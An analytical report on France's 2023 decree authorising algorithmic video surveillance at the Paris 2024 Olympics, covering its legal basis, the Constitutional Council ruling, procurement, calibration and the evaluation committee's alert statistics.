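# France's Decree 2023-828 on algorithmic video surveillance for the Paris 2024 Olympics

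## What the Decree allowed and why it needed a law

Decree 2023-828 of 28 August 2023 (the Decree) set the detailed rules for a French trial of algorithmic video analysis, in which software examines live camera images and alerts a human operator when it detects an event it was programmed to find. Parliament had created the trial in Article 10 of Law 2023-380 of 19 May 2023, the law for the Paris 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games, and set it to end on 31 March 2025. The alerts were for the national police and gendarmerie, fire and rescue services, municipal police, and the security staff of two transport operators, the national railway SNCF and the Paris operator RATP. Besides the Games, the trial could cover concerts, festivals and football matches.

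*Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024), a legal guide from CNIL, France's independent data-protection authority, defines an "augmented" camera as a video device, which may already be in place, coupled with software that analyses the image automatically. Critics prefer the term algorithmic video surveillance, or VSA.

A high-definition frame holds more than two million pixels. The program turns their colours, positions and changes over time into statistical features, and learns from large amounts of footage which features go with which event. From footage of cyclists, for example, it learns to distinguish them from people on scooters. *Contribution extérieure* (Piédallu, Dujardin and colleagues, 2023), a brief against the law from five French associations, explains that engineers can correct a wrong result but cannot readily trace how the network reached it. When the program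 finds a match, it raises an alert, such as a pictogram on the operator's screen. The operator looks at the image and decides whether to send someone, keep watching or ignore the alert.

Algorithmic video surveillance appeals to operators such as SNCF, which has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them. These figures come from the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of the committee that the government set up to assess the trial.

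Article 3 of the Decree allows the software to flag eight "predetermined events":

- abandoned objects;
- the presence or use of weapons;
- a person or vehicle going against the common direction of travel;
- a person or vehicle entering, or present in, a forbidden or sensitive zone;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- crowd movement;
- excessive density of people;
- outbreaks of fire.

The government drew these events from a national risk analysis, which the Olympic intelligence centre prepared with 25 public and private bodies. The analysis ranked risks by likelihood and consequence. Among the most critical were lone attackers with firearms, intrusions into reserved areas, dense crowds that might surge after an incident, and abandoned bags that bring in bomb-disposal teams and delay spectators. The list is closed, and it restricts what the software may do with each event. For example,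 the software may detect an abandoned bag but may not search for its owner.

### The limits in Article 10

Parliament allowed the software to be used only to secure sporting, recreational or cultural events whose attendance or circumstances put them at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A risk to property alone does not qualify. The cameras must cover the venue, its surroundings, public transport vehicles and premises, or the roads that serve them. The prefect, who represents the state in a department, must authorise each use in advance. In Paris, the police prefect does this.

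The analysis must happen in real time, so police cannot use the software to search recordings for a suspect. CNIL (2024) noted in a formal notice that some Interior Ministry investigators have searched stored footage since 2015 with other programs, such as BriefCam's, which fall under separate rules for judicial investigations. However, the evaluation committee reads Article 10 as allowing law enforcement as a by-product of protecting people.

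Article 10 bans facial recognition, biometric identification and any use of biometric data, although there was a lasting dispute over whether analysing a silhouette or gait counts as biometric. Users may not link the software to other files of personal data, so an alert cannot bring up a name from a police database. The software may only produce alerts. No decision about an individual and no prosecution can be based on an alert alone, and the people running the system must keep control of it at all times. The authorities must also tell the public in advance that the software will be used, unless circumstances prevent it or the notice would defeat the purpose.

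The Decree added that users may keep the data only as long as strictly necessary, for at most twelve months, and never past the end of the trial. People in the images can ask for access, correction or erasure, but they have no right to object to the analysis.

### The gap in the law before 2023

French cities and transport operators had turned to algorithmic video surveillance well before Parliament legislated on it. Nice, Marseille, Saint-Étienne and Valenciennes all acquired tools under "safe city" projects. La Quadrature du Net (2023), a digital-rights association that fought the Marseille contract in court, described that city's system as meant to cover every feed in the municipal network, which had 1,500 cameras in February 2018, more than 1,000 of them working. In 2019, SNCF obtained a favourable opinion from CNIL for a trial of non-biometric tools for following people. It then joined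 RATP in Prevent, a €13.3 million European programme whose software was meant to detect an abandoned object and locate its owner from clues such as the colour of their clothes.

Article 34 of the French Constitution requires Parliament, rather than a mayor or minister, to set the rules on the fundamental guarantees of civil liberties. The Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser and France's top administrative court, wrote in a March 2022 report that the most intrusive systems, including automated analysis of images from public spaces, might need Parliament's express approval and specific safeguards.

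In its July 2022 position, CNIL went further, holding that software for detecting suspicious or unlawful behaviour changed both the degree and the nature of remote surveillance in the street. It found that general data-protection law was not a sufficient basis for using such software, even temporarily at particular events, and nor were the regulatory powers of the government or mayors. CNIL also objected to the technology's spread through uncoordinated local initiatives. In its view, only legislators could decide, through a specific law and after democratic debate, whether such tools were legitimate at all.

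When Parliament acted, the claim that the earlier tools lacked a legal basis was well supported by advisers and a regulator but largely untested in court. In June 2023 the Marseille administrative court refused to end the city's contract, without deciding whether the system was lawful. An appeal court annulled that judgment in October 2024, but only because the city had to be treated as having completed the contract before the first ruling.

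Article 10 made their position harder to defend and left some users less able to use algorithmic video analysis than before. Veesion, which sells software to detect suspicious gestures, challenged CNIL's finding that its product did not comply with data-protection law, but an urgent-applications judge at the Conseil d'État rejected the challenge in June 2024. SNCF and RATP cancelled the operational tests they had planned for Prevent in 2024, partly because Article 10 does not allow a search for a bag's owner.

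The political push for a law came from the crowd failures at the Champions League football final of 28 May 2022. Officials had already drafted a provision for an earlier security bill, on which the Conseil d'État gave an opinion in October 2021. After the final, the government's delegate for major sporting events and two Senate committees each recommended a legal framework for the software. They all wanted it to count people and detect crowd movements, and the delegate also wanted it to detect abnormal situations more broadly. Only two of the eight types of event listed in the Decree, crowd movement and excessive density, correspond closely to what went wrong at the final.

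CNIL gave its opinion on the resulting bill on 8 December 2022 (deliberation 2022-118). *Recours au Conseil constitutionnel* (Panot and Chatelain, 2023), the deputies' later challenge to the law, quotes it at length. CNIL warned that the bill's criteria could cover a great many situations and recommended reading them narrowly. It added that the software can have high error rates in some circumstances and do worse than a human observer. It therefore advised the government to choose the events based on what the algorithms could detect. The Conseil d'État, in its own opinion, saw no constitutional objection to a trial with these limits of time and place.

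### The constitutional challenge

In France, sixty deputies can send a newly adopted law to the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel) before it takes effect. More than sixty did so on 17 April 2023, led by Mathilde Panot of La France insoumise and Cyrielle Chatelain of the Greens.

Panot and Chatelain based their vagueness argument on the doctrine of "negative incompetence", which forbids Parliament to hand the government a choice that the Constitution reserves to Parliament. Article 10 referred to "predetermined events" but left a decree to define them, specify when detecting them was justified and set the training staff would need. Panot and Chatelain argued that the list of events was itself one of the fundamental guarantees that Article 34 of the Constitution requires Parliament to write.

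They also called the intrusion disproportionate because it reached far beyond the Games and into moments of private life. In their example, a parent walks against the flow of a crowd to look for a child, the software flags the parent as abnormal, and a police check may follow. They objected to the length of the trial because Article 10 would expire more than six months after the Paralympics ended on 8 September 2024. *Amendement n° CL61*, from Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues in the Socialist group, would have limited the software to the Games themselves, from 26 July to 8 September 2024, but it failed.

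Seven NGOs, including Privacy International and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, told the Council that the plan was unconstitutional. The title of their brief, INCLO's *Amicus curiae*, refers to facial recognition, although Article 10 prohibits it. The five French associations made a more relevant objection. Piédallu and colleagues argued that the government had given Parliament no technical study showing how the software worked or that it could reliably reveal a terrorist risk.

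The government argued that the software was necessary mainly because the police had far too many cameras to watch live, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). In 2020 the Paris police could draw on 3,762 cameras of their own and 37,800 belonging to others, and software might find an abandoned parcel before a patrol did. That is a good reason to want help, but it does not establish that the software would catch what people miss. On this point, the associations seem to have been right about the evidence in 2023.

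The Council nevertheless upheld Article 10 in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). It first conceded to the critics that, although the software does not change how cameras collect images, systematic automated analysis greatly increases the number and precision of the facts that can be extracted from them. Such a system therefore needs special safeguards to protect privacy.

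The Council then found the safeguards sufficient. Parliament was pursuing a legitimate constitutional aim, preventing threats to public order, and had confined the software to events with particular risks. A prefect could authorise it only where proportionate, in a reasoned decision that could be challenged before a judge. Each authorisation lasted no more than a month and could be renewed only if the grounds still held. The Council also relied on public notice, the bans on biometrics and on links with other files, and the rule that no decision may rest on an alert alone. It rejected the complaint about duration. But before making the system permanent, Parliament would have to weigh the results of the evaluation, including how well the software prevented threats to public order, and the Council could then examine the system again.

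The Council's January 2022 decision to strike down a trial of drones by municipal police helps explain the outcome. It did so, among other reasons, because the drones could cover any sporting or cultural event, whether or not it faced a serious risk, and because the prefect had no power to end an authorisation at any time. Article 10 avoided the first defect but only narrowly avoided the second, since it said that a prefect "may" suspend or end an authorisation once the grounds for it have lapsed. In its one reservation, the Council held that the prefect must then end the authorisation immediately. The reservation is binding, and Article 10 is constitutional only if read that way.

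### Whether the ruling answers the vagueness argument

The Constitutional Council ruled that Parliament could leave the list of events the software would detect to a decree, since the law had fixed the purpose and the type of risk, provided the government consulted CNIL first. The government also had to make sure, subject to review by the courts, that each event could present or reveal a risk of terrorism or serious harm at the gatherings where it occurred, and that software could detect it without biometric data. In its commentary, the Council adds that it meant to draw the government's attention to the need to choose the events precisely.

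In May 2023, nobody could tell from the law which events the software would look for. The Council approved the method for choosing the events before they had been chosen, so it could not weigh the intrusion of detecting any particular event against its usefulness. Proportionality depends a good deal on the event. Looking for flames in a station corridor intrudes on hardly anyone, whereas checking which way people walk involves everyone in the corridor.

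The Decree supplied the list of events three months later, and it was narrower than critics had reason to fear. Piédallu and colleagues had quoted a catalogue from the software company Evitech that listed frequent stops, walking too slowly and crouching as suspicious. None of these is among the Decree's eight events. The associations had also worried that software that detects people lying down would single out the homeless, but the Decree covers a person on the ground only "after a fall".

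The Decree's list is still vague in places. It includes movement against the common direction, so the deputies' example of a parent searching for a child could still trigger an alert. It puts no number on "excessive" density and does not define a "sensitive" zone. Both are decided during calibration, the work of setting the zones, events and thresholds for each camera. The Council also did not make CNIL's advice about detection performance a condition of its approval. The government chose the eight events for the risks they might reveal, before anyone had shown that software could detect all of them in a real crowd.

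## The steps from buying the software to switching it on

Before the software could analyse live camera feeds, the state had to buy it and the Interior Ministry had to supervise its set-up. The user service then had to sign an agreement with the state and send documents to CNIL, and a prefect had to authorise the software for a particular event. All this had to happen between the end of August 2023, when the government issued the Decree, and the opening ceremony on 26 July 2024. The ministry launched the tender in August and notified the winners in December, which left the user services about four months for their first tests. The Comité d'évaluation attributes several of the trial's problems to this timetable.

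Article 10 obliged the government to seek CNIL's opinion on the draft Decree and to attach an impact assessment. CNIL later advised on test criteria and public notices, and received documents about each use.

### Buying the software

Only the state could develop the software, commission it or buy it. SNCF, RATP and the cities could use only what the state had chosen. In its opinion on the bill, the Conseil d'État said the initiative should stay with the state because so much was at stake in a first use of artificial intelligence to help keep public order. The ministry was short of time, so it bought the software from private companies.

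The law required the training data to be relevant, adequate and representative, and the supplier to be able to identify and prevent bias and errors. The software had to record its alerts automatically, and a validation report had to confirm that it had been tested in conditions close to real use. An outside supplier also had to hand over full technical documentation and declare its current interests and those of the previous five years. The Assemblée nationale's table of implementing measures lists Decree 2023-855 of 4 September 2023 as the text governing that declaration.

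The public has little chance of checking the result. The legal researcher Maxime de la Bruyère, in *La sécurité des Jeux*, notes that French law on access to administrative documents seems to open an algorithm's source code only where the algorithm underlies a decision about an individual. Article 10 forbids such decisions, which removes that ground for seeing the code. He expects trade secrecy would block access anyway.

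The tender narrowed the trial further. Article 10 allowed the software to analyse images from drones, but the state excluded them because it judged the technology too immature. It also excluded software that keeps learning from the images it analyses, for reasons the committee describes only as political, administrative and technical. Suppliers trained their software before delivery, and its performance then stayed fixed. This probably made the software easier to audit, since the version in service was the one delivered, but nobody could retrain it on the mistakes it made in a real station.

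According to the committee, collecting footage during the trial for further training was outside the legal framework, and nobody did it. This is a little surprising, because in March 2023 the National Assembly's law committee adopted an amendment to the bill, *Amendement n° CL506* (Vuilletet, 2023), that provided for using a sample of real camera images, selected under the state's responsibility, to improve detection. CNIL also seems to have expected something similar. In its opinion on the separate decree about evaluating the trial, it asked for notices wherever cameras would capture images for later training.

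The national metrology laboratory, LNE, tested five competing products in two rounds, using footage that the ministry had made for the purpose. CNIL's staff helped set the criteria. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, then examined the products' security.

The ministry gave 60% of the marks to technical quality and 40% to price. Detection performance in the tests made up 36.67% of the technical mark, so it counted for about 22% of the total. Bidders' software had to detect intrusions into a forbidden or sensitive zone, crowd movement and abnormal density. Detecting abandoned objects, weapons, people on the ground and fires was optional, and the committee does not list movement in the wrong direction in either group. A company could therefore win without being able to detect a weapon, although the government had ranked lone attackers with firearms among the most critical threats in its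 risk analysis.

The contract had three regional lots and one for public transport. To get several products tried, the ministry barred any company from ranking first in more than one region. Wintics came first for the Paris region and for transport, Videtics for the lot that included the south-east, and ChapsVision for the remaining regions. Users could turn to a lower-ranked company only if the first-ranked one declined, and none did. Every user except Cannes was in the Paris region, so Wintics supplied the police prefecture, SNCF and RATP, Videtics supplied Cannes, and ChapsVision had no users.

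### Calibrating the cameras

Under Article 7 of the Decree, an Interior Ministry official supervises calibration, and the ministry is legally responsible for the data at this stage. The team enters the events, zones and thresholds for each camera, then runs the software on live images and adjusts the settings to reduce false alarms. No one acts on the alerts during these tests.

The zones work only if the camera's view stays still. When a camera turns or zooms, a zone may fall outside the picture or cover something irrelevant. Cannes had 997 cameras, most of them movable, and used 17. The Paris police generally installed separate cameras without optical zoom, including portable units that sent their images over the 4G network.

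Calibration did not require a prefect's authorisation. When it lasted more than a week, an impact assessment usually existed, but CNIL did not receive it because the Decree did not require it to be sent. The software could therefore analyse passers-by for days before a prefect had considered the event or CNIL had received any document about it. SNCF calibrated the software for nearly two weeks before each of its early events, which lasted one to three days. The public notices were already up during calibration.

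The user services' main complaint was that they had too little time and freedom to get the settings right. Article 10 allowed the software only for qualifying events, so they could not keep adjusting it between events. In Cannes, a ministry representative had to be present, which limited calibration for the May 2024 film festival to four days. The system then produced hundreds of alerts, and officers found it "discouraging". RATP wanted direct access to Wintics to run simulations. It also considered testing crowd-movement detection in a closed station with only its own staff, but held back because it was unsure that this was legal.

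Article 8 limits storage to twelve months from the recording of the images, but does not make clear which stage the limit covers. The article follows Article 7, which is in the Decree's chapter on design, so the limit may have been intended for footage used to design the software. The committee applies it to the whole trial. The difference mattered little in practice, because no user kept operational images for more than 30 days.

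### Agreement, documents and authorisation

Under Article 12, SNCF, RATP and Cannes each had to sign agreements with the state to receive the software and repay what the ministry had spent on their behalf. SNCF signed seven, RATP five and Cannes four. Article 14 then required the user service to update the impact assessment for the particular use and to send CNIL a commitment to comply with the rules.

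The prefect checked that the service was entitled to use the software, that the event qualified, and that its size or security context justified the analysis. The area and duration had to be proportionate, and the public notice had to be suitable. The prefect's order named the event, the area and the situations to detect. It could last a month at most, and CNIL had to receive a copy. From then on, Article 13 made the user service responsible for the data in place of the ministry.

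The prefect largely determines how strict this check is. De la Bruyère observes that the Decree does not define the "circumstances" that put an event at particular risk, and that any gathering above a certain size can endanger the people in it. In Paris, the order for the Olympics, which La Quadrature du Net (2024) attacked in a complaint, authorised the police prefecture to use Wintics's Cityvision software from 26 July to 11 August, for seven of the eight predetermined events. The police prefect was ruling on a request from his own technology directorate, which made review by a judge all the more important.

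The prefect signed the order authorising the software on 25 July, the day before the opening ceremony, but the prefecture did not publish it until 30 July. For the first four days, the software ran under an order that the public could not read and so could hardly challenge. The prefecture expressed regret, blamed an internal failure at a very busy time and said it had made sure this did not happen again. The Comité d'évaluation recorded this as the only authorisation published so late, but found that the delay had weakened the right to go to court, which the Constitutional Council had counted among the safeguards when it upheld Article 10.

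The Defender of Rights, France's independent rights ombudsman, had alerted the committee to the delay. She proposed that authorities publish each authorisation 48 hours before the event. In this case the prefect signed only a day ahead, so even immediate publication would have missed that deadline. The committee did not learn in time that the prefecture was using the software at some Olympic sites, including Versailles.

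### Who saw the alerts

Article 15 opens the alerts only to individually authorised members of the services named in the law, which for a city means its municipal police. They must first receive training in data protection and in using the software. The four users met these duties in rather different ways:

| User service | Training in the trial | Images kept for | Public notices |
|---|---|---|---|
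| Police prefecture | One two-hour module | Up to 30 days | 40 A3 posters |
| SNCF | Three two-hour modules, one of them on ethics | 14 days, in its ordinary video system | 150 A3 or A4 posters |
| RATP | About one hour, plus data protection | 24 hours | Posters at station entrances and on platforms |
| Cannes | One day per event | 30 days | Rigid panels like motorway signs |

SNCF added its ethics module voluntarily. The police prefecture gave no separate training on civil liberties, saying that all police officers cover the subject in their basic training. Two hours may well be enough to learn the software, which the committee found easy to use, but it seems short for learning when to distrust an alert. Article 10 relies on the operator to make that judgment. The software did not mark the part of the image that had triggered the alert, so the operator had to work out the reason alone.

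The restriction on access caused particular trouble in Cannes, where the city's civilian camera operators were not allowed to handle alerts. During the festival, nine municipal police officers took turns staffing a room separate from the main video centre, one at a time, around the clock. Afterwards, the city mainly asked for trained civilian operators to be allowed to do this work.

Article 16 requires users to keep logs for twelve months showing who consulted the data, when and why. They must also keep a register of what they did about each alert. The Comité d'évaluation found such records at all four users. At the first Cannes test, however, the supplier had not provided individual logins for officers, which made it hard to establish who had looked at what. Cannes and its supplier corrected this for later events.

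### Informing the public

CNIL recommended notices at the sites as well as general information from the ministry, and the users followed this advice. CNIL staff also discussed the posters' wording and design with the users. The posters listed the situations the software would detect and, except in Cannes, had a QR code linking to a fuller explanation online.

Few people seem to have noticed the information about the trial. Committee members repeatedly found that the posters, especially the A4 ones, were too small for passers-by, and that even people who knew about the trial often missed them. They also thought the term "augmented video protection" and its logo explained too little. During the Olympics, 32 people viewed SNCF's web page about the trial, and nobody asked the company for access to their data.

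The committee suggests that people may not have seen the posters, may not have felt concerned, or may not have understood what the trial involved. A small study supports the first and last of these explanations. Sciences Po students working with CNIL interviewed 40 SNCF passengers during the early tests and concluded that the notices were ineffective and that people struggled to tell this software from facial recognition.

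Weak notice also undermines the rights of access, correction and erasure in Article 17. As La Quadrature du Net argues, people who receive no information cannot know what rights they have. Over the whole trial, SNCF received 11 requests and granted three, which meant it had to anonymise 24 video clips. The other eight concerned stations outside the trial or gave too little detail to identify the person. RATP received three requests, all from people whom the software had not flagged, and Cannes received none.

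The right of access is awkward to use even for someone who knows about it. An employee has to search the recordings by hand, using details such as the time, the place and the person's clothing, before the ordinary retention period ends, which is three days for most RATP cameras. Erasure is also difficult, because the committee found no certified tool that guarantees irreversible anonymisation of video.

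The committee found no use of the software outside the events, places and purposes that the law allowed. It based its findings on documents, site visits, interviews and the users' own reports. CNIL's president had appointed two of the committee's members and spoke with it regularly. But the committee mentioned no CNIL inspection during the Games in its findings on compliance, so those findings do not show whether CNIL inspected the systems in use or what CNIL found.

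### RATP at the Olympics

RATP, for example, already had more than 14,000 cameras and added none for the Olympics trial. It chose four events for the software to detect: intrusion, crowd movement, excessive density and abandoned objects. It calibrated 830 cameras in 48 stations in ten days, then ran the software for 20 days.

The system could analyse 300 streams at once, so RATP selected a new set of 250 to 300 cameras every two or three days to follow the event schedule. At any moment the software analysed at most 36% of the cameras prepared for it, or about 2% of RATP's network. For the Paralympics, RATP used 558 cameras and spent no further days on calibration.

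On a platform where the software is set to detect abandoned objects, cameras send their images over an isolated network to one of three servers that run the software. If a passenger leaves a suitcase there and it meets the settings for that zone, an alert appears in a dedicated room away from the security control centre. An operator there looks for the cause and checks the views from neighbouring cameras, with a colleague if in doubt. The system keeps the images for 24 hours to allow these checks.

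If the alert seemed justified, the operator called the control centre and identified the camera and the type of event, and the centre decided whether to send someone. RATP used a separate room because fitting more screens into the control centre would have been difficult. This meant the centre didn't have to deal with alerts that operators had dismissed, but it added a step before anyone could go to the platform.

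## What the trial measured

During the Olympics, RATP's operators passed 14 of the software's 2,085 alerts to the security control centre. That ratio could reflect poor software, careful operators or stations already full of staff. The evaluation committee was responsible for sorting out such explanations. Decree 2023-939 of 11 October 2023 required it to assess the software's technical performance, its effect on event security, and its effect on safety and civil liberties, including how the public saw the software.

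### The evaluation and its limits

Christian Vigouroux chaired the committee. Thirteen members were independent: two deputies, two senators, two people nominated by CNIL's president, two nominated by the Academy of Technologies, four civil-liberties specialists proposed by the chair, and the mayor of a town outside the trial. Another ten represented the users and the state, including the police prefect, SNCF, RATP and Cannes. One of them, Julie Mercier, also chaired the steering committee that coordinated the trial. The users could have given a separate opinion on technical performance, but both groups approved the same text. The users therefore approved an assessment of their own results, though it was not a flattering one.

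The committee began work in February 2024, after the ministry had fixed the technical requirements and chosen the suppliers, and the minister did not formally appoint its members until June. It adopted its evaluation protocol only on 25 July, after the users had run about fifteen tests. The users supplied the committee's figures, and each user chose its own indicators. The figures stop in December 2024, three months before the trial ended.

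The first operational use came on 19 April 2024, for a Black Eyed Peas concert. By the end of December the users had run the software at 33 events: 14 for the police prefecture, eight for RATP, seven for SNCF and four for Cannes. At its widest the trial covered about 70 sites and 800 cameras. These totals add together the largest number each user ran in a single test. Most of the prefecture's Olympic sites had fewer than ten cameras, with the software set to detect one to three types of event.

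By 6 January 2025 the Interior Ministry had committed about €886,000 for the software: roughly €385,000 for RATP, €238,000 for SNCF, €222,000 for the police prefecture and €41,000 for Cannes. These sums appear to leave out the users' staff time and equipment, such as the servers RATP bought for the trial.

### What counts as a correct alert

If someone abandons a bag and the software raises an alert, the alert is a true positive. An alert with no abandoned bag is a false positive, and an abandoned bag with no alert is a false negative. Engineers usually report precision, the share of alerts that are true positives, and recall, the share of real events that the software detects.

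The trial measured almost nothing but precision. Measuring recall requires someone to watch the same footage and note what the software missed, which users rarely did. The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for checks on a sample of footage, and would have liked staff to stage intrusions or leave bags in front of the cameras. A few users made occasional checks. SNCF reviewed the incidents reported to its command post and found none that matched an event, camera and period in the trial. It also looked at overcrowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, but none of the cameras set to detect density had a view of it.

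The police prefecture made no such checks on its own initiative. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing venue east of Paris, the software flagged two police patrols that had entered a forbidden zone. When the committee asked whether other patrols had entered undetected, the prefecture established that there had been only those two. This result is encouraging but is based on only two cases.

A high precision score can mean very little without recall. Software that raised one correct alert and missed 99 other events would have a precision of 100%. SNCF reported 100% precision for density at the Olympics, based on five alerts. Users could also improve their precision by raising the alert threshold, which reduces false alarms but risks missing real events. Several did this for density and crowd movement.

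A correct alert can also be useless. When the software flags a maintenance worker on the tracks, it has correctly detected someone in a forbidden zone, but nobody needs to respond. An alert about a suitcase whose owner is standing just outside the picture is harder to classify. The committee was inclined to accept such an alert as correct, since the operator can check the neighbouring cameras.

The counts are also of alerts rather than events, and one event can produce many alerts. RATP set a minimum of 30 seconds between two alerts for the same event type in the same zone of a camera's view. A worker who stayed on the tracks for ten minutes could therefore generate about twenty "true positives".

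### The users' figures

The fullest counts come from the two transport operators at the Olympics and from the police prefecture at the Paralympics.

| User and period | Event | Alerts | False positives | Operationally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |
| RATP, Olympics | Excessive density | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
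| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 270 | 168 (62%) | 21 |
| Police prefecture, Paralympics | Excessive density | 401 | 42 (10%) | Not given by event |
| Police prefecture, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 | Not given by event |
| Police prefecture, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 (43%) | Not given by event |
| Police prefecture, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | Not given by event |

The gap between accuracy and usefulness was clearest at RATP. About 79% of its intrusion alerts were correct, yet fewer than 1% were worth passing on. Across the three event types, 2,085 alerts produced 14 relevant cases, or 0.7%. The Comité d'évaluation elsewhere gives RATP's Olympic total as 1,569 alerts, but that figure includes only the true positives (1,222, 42 and 305) and omits 516 false alerts. At the Paralympics, operators passed on seven cases from 472 alerts.

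Similarly, only 21 of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts were for relevant objects. SNCF treated an object as relevant if its contents were hidden or it was dangerous in itself, such as a suitcase, an opaque bin bag or a gas cylinder. Station furniture caused 94 false alerts, reflections, puddles or lighting caused 35, and another 39 were false for other reasons. The remaining 102 alerts were correct, but 81 of them were for cleaning and maintenance equipment.

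SNCF's figures for intrusion alerts are inconsistent. It reported 989 alerts of all types at the Olympics, more than 80% of them correct. Subtracting the 102 correct alerts for objects and the five for density leaves at least 685 correct intrusion alerts. But SNCF's total for six events over 56 days, which must include the Games, is only 660 correct intrusion alerts and 233 false ones. If the six-event total is right, between 59% and 78% of alerts at the Olympics were correct. The committee printed both sets of figures without explaining the difference, so it is better not to rely on the 80% claim.

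The police prefecture collected no statistics during the Olympics, saying its officers had not yet made the software part of their work. At the Paralympics it counted 431 alerts, of which 55 led the command room to take some action. That 13% rate is far above RATP's, but the two are not directly comparable because RATP counted cases that went to a second control room, while the prefecture counted alerts that its command room acted on. The prefecture's list has no figures for intrusion, although intrusion prompted its one recorded intervention.

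Cannes had by far the worst experience. Over the thirteen days of the May 2024 film festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms, or about two a minute, day and night, for the single officer on duty. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them and never had to send anyone. SNCF ran up to 300 cameras at once and averaged about 28 alerts a day across its six events. It needed no extra staff to handle them.

Cannes did better later in the year, at a music awards ceremony, a marathon and the Christmas market. The city chose lower cameras with suitable resolution, worked more closely with its supplier and raised the alert thresholds. Officers who had found the first test discouraging now wanted to continue. The evidence for this improvement is mainly what officers and managers told a committee member who visited on 11 December, and the higher thresholds would have reduced alarms even if detection had not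 improved. At the marathon, however, the software treated the wrong direction of travel as the permitted one, and the supplier did not correct this before the race ended.

### Results by type of event

Detection was most reliable for intrusion and movement in the wrong direction. SNCF's software detected people crossing railway tracks and people entering closed areas to urinate. At one Olympic site, committee members saw a single step in the wrong direction set off an alert.

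Perspective caused the most common error in intrusion detection. In a flat camera image, the head and chest of someone standing on a platform can overlap the tracks. Staff can redraw the zone to avoid this, but a person sitting on the platform edge, who really is in danger, also appears to be on both the platform and the track. SNCF had trouble excluding the outlines of trains, and the software flagged passengers as they got on and off. Shadows and reflections also caused false alerts, as did branches, animals and insects at Vaires-sur-Marne.

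Density detection was fairly precise, but the thresholds were often high. One typical setting triggered an alert only when more than ten people were packed at over five per square metre, which helps explain why Cannes recorded no density alert during a crowded festival. Camera height also affected detection. The software had difficulty counting tightly packed people from the prefecture's high cameras, while cameras too close to the crowd did not capture whole bodies.

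The trial produced very little evidence about crowd movement, even though crowd failures had prompted the law. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it had no alerts at the Olympics and only one beforehand, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF had two alerts, and Cannes had none at the festival. Groups walking calmly in the same direction could trigger a false alert. The Comité d'évaluation first lists crowd movement among the broadly satisfactory event types and then calls the results for it uncertain, which fits the data much better.

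The transport operators most wanted to detect abandoned objects. SNCF sets up a security perimeter around an average of 14,000 a year. But the software worked well mainly when the space around a bag was empty, which is unusual in a busy station. It raised false alerts when the owner was sitting down, wore clothes the same colour as the wall, or had their legs hidden behind the luggage. A stranger standing near an abandoned bag could also suppress a real alert, because the software could not tell one person from another.

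The software also flagged benches, signs and bins as abandoned objects. More worryingly, it did the same with people who were sitting or standing still, notably homeless people. An operator can dismiss such an alert at a glance, but it still directs attention to someone who has merely stayed in one place.

Only Cannes tested weapon detection, because Wintics, which supplied the other three users, had judged its own product too weak at detecting weapons. At the festival, the software used in Cannes could raise an alert when someone stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed some police weapons held close to the body. By the Christmas market it detected soldiers' rifles and toy guns, but bag straps and pushchairs still caused false alerts. The software can detect only visible weapons, and an alert about a gunman is useful only if police are seconds away.

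Fire detection and detection of people on the ground performed worst. Car headlights, emergency lights, illuminated signs and sunlight on fountains produced fire alerts. Software meant to detect people who had fallen could not distinguish them from people sitting or lying down by choice, and in Cannes it flagged the pavement. The prefecture dropped detection of people on the ground after calibration because objects of a similar size caused so many false alerts.

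Some problems affected several event types. Users had calibrated their cameras in fine weather and had to switch some off temporarily when heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympics. At the Gare du Nord, puddles set off abandoned-object alerts, as did furniture added for the Games. Detection worsened at night, even with infrared, and 4G connections sometimes carried too few images per second. Corridors and other enclosed spaces gave better results than open ones, perhaps because of where the cameras were.

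### Interventions and the effect of heavy policing

The Comité d'évaluation found extremely few situations that required intervention and that staff would have missed without the software. SNCF had seven: three before the Games, three intrusions during the Olympics, and an abandoned object at the Gare du Nord during the Paralympics, which led to a security perimeter and a dog team. In one intrusion, a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord went under the front of a train, and police later arrested them. Another alert, for a person in a closed tunnel, was the only one that led to an official offence report. SNCF's share of the contract works out at about €34,000 per intervention, though this would presumably fall with longer use.

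The police prefecture intervened once, for an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne. In Cannes, municipal police went to check a weapon at the Christmas market's funfair and found a blunt katana that someone had won as a prize. RATP claims 62 "operational interventions" over the whole trial, but the committee describes these as cases that operators passed to the control centre. Only a few led staff to act on the ground.

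The Olympics were a poor setting for showing that the software was useful. Police, soldiers, transport staff, private guards and volunteers filled the venues and stations and could see most problems for themselves. RATP says this is why so few of its correct alerts went any further. At the Yves-du-Manoir stadium, the prefecture had pointed one camera at a side entrance closed to the public, where police were already checking everyone. Commanders also preferred methods they knew for an event of this size. Before the Games they had been slow to release officers for training, and someone had to watch for the software's alerts full time.

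The software can help only where there are too few people to notice an event but enough to respond to it. At Vaires-sur-Marne, which met both conditions, the prefecture used it to watch a large uninhabited area across the river from the venue, with bicycle patrols within reach and drones to check what had caused an alert. SNCF chose its stations for similar reasons. It left out those near the Stade de France, which had plenty of staff, and those where nobody could arrive in time.

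SNCF argues that the software would have led to many more interventions in an ordinary period. This is plausible for people on the tracks at night, since the operators already know that most intrusions happen then and that patrols cannot cover the whole network. It is less convincing for abandoned objects, because most of those alerts were false ones triggered by benches, buckets and puddles, which would still happen with fewer police present. The trial could not test this argument because Article 10 limited the software to major events. The Sénat, the upper house of Parliament, stated in the heading of its discussion that the trial had not allowed a real assessment of whether the software was worth using.

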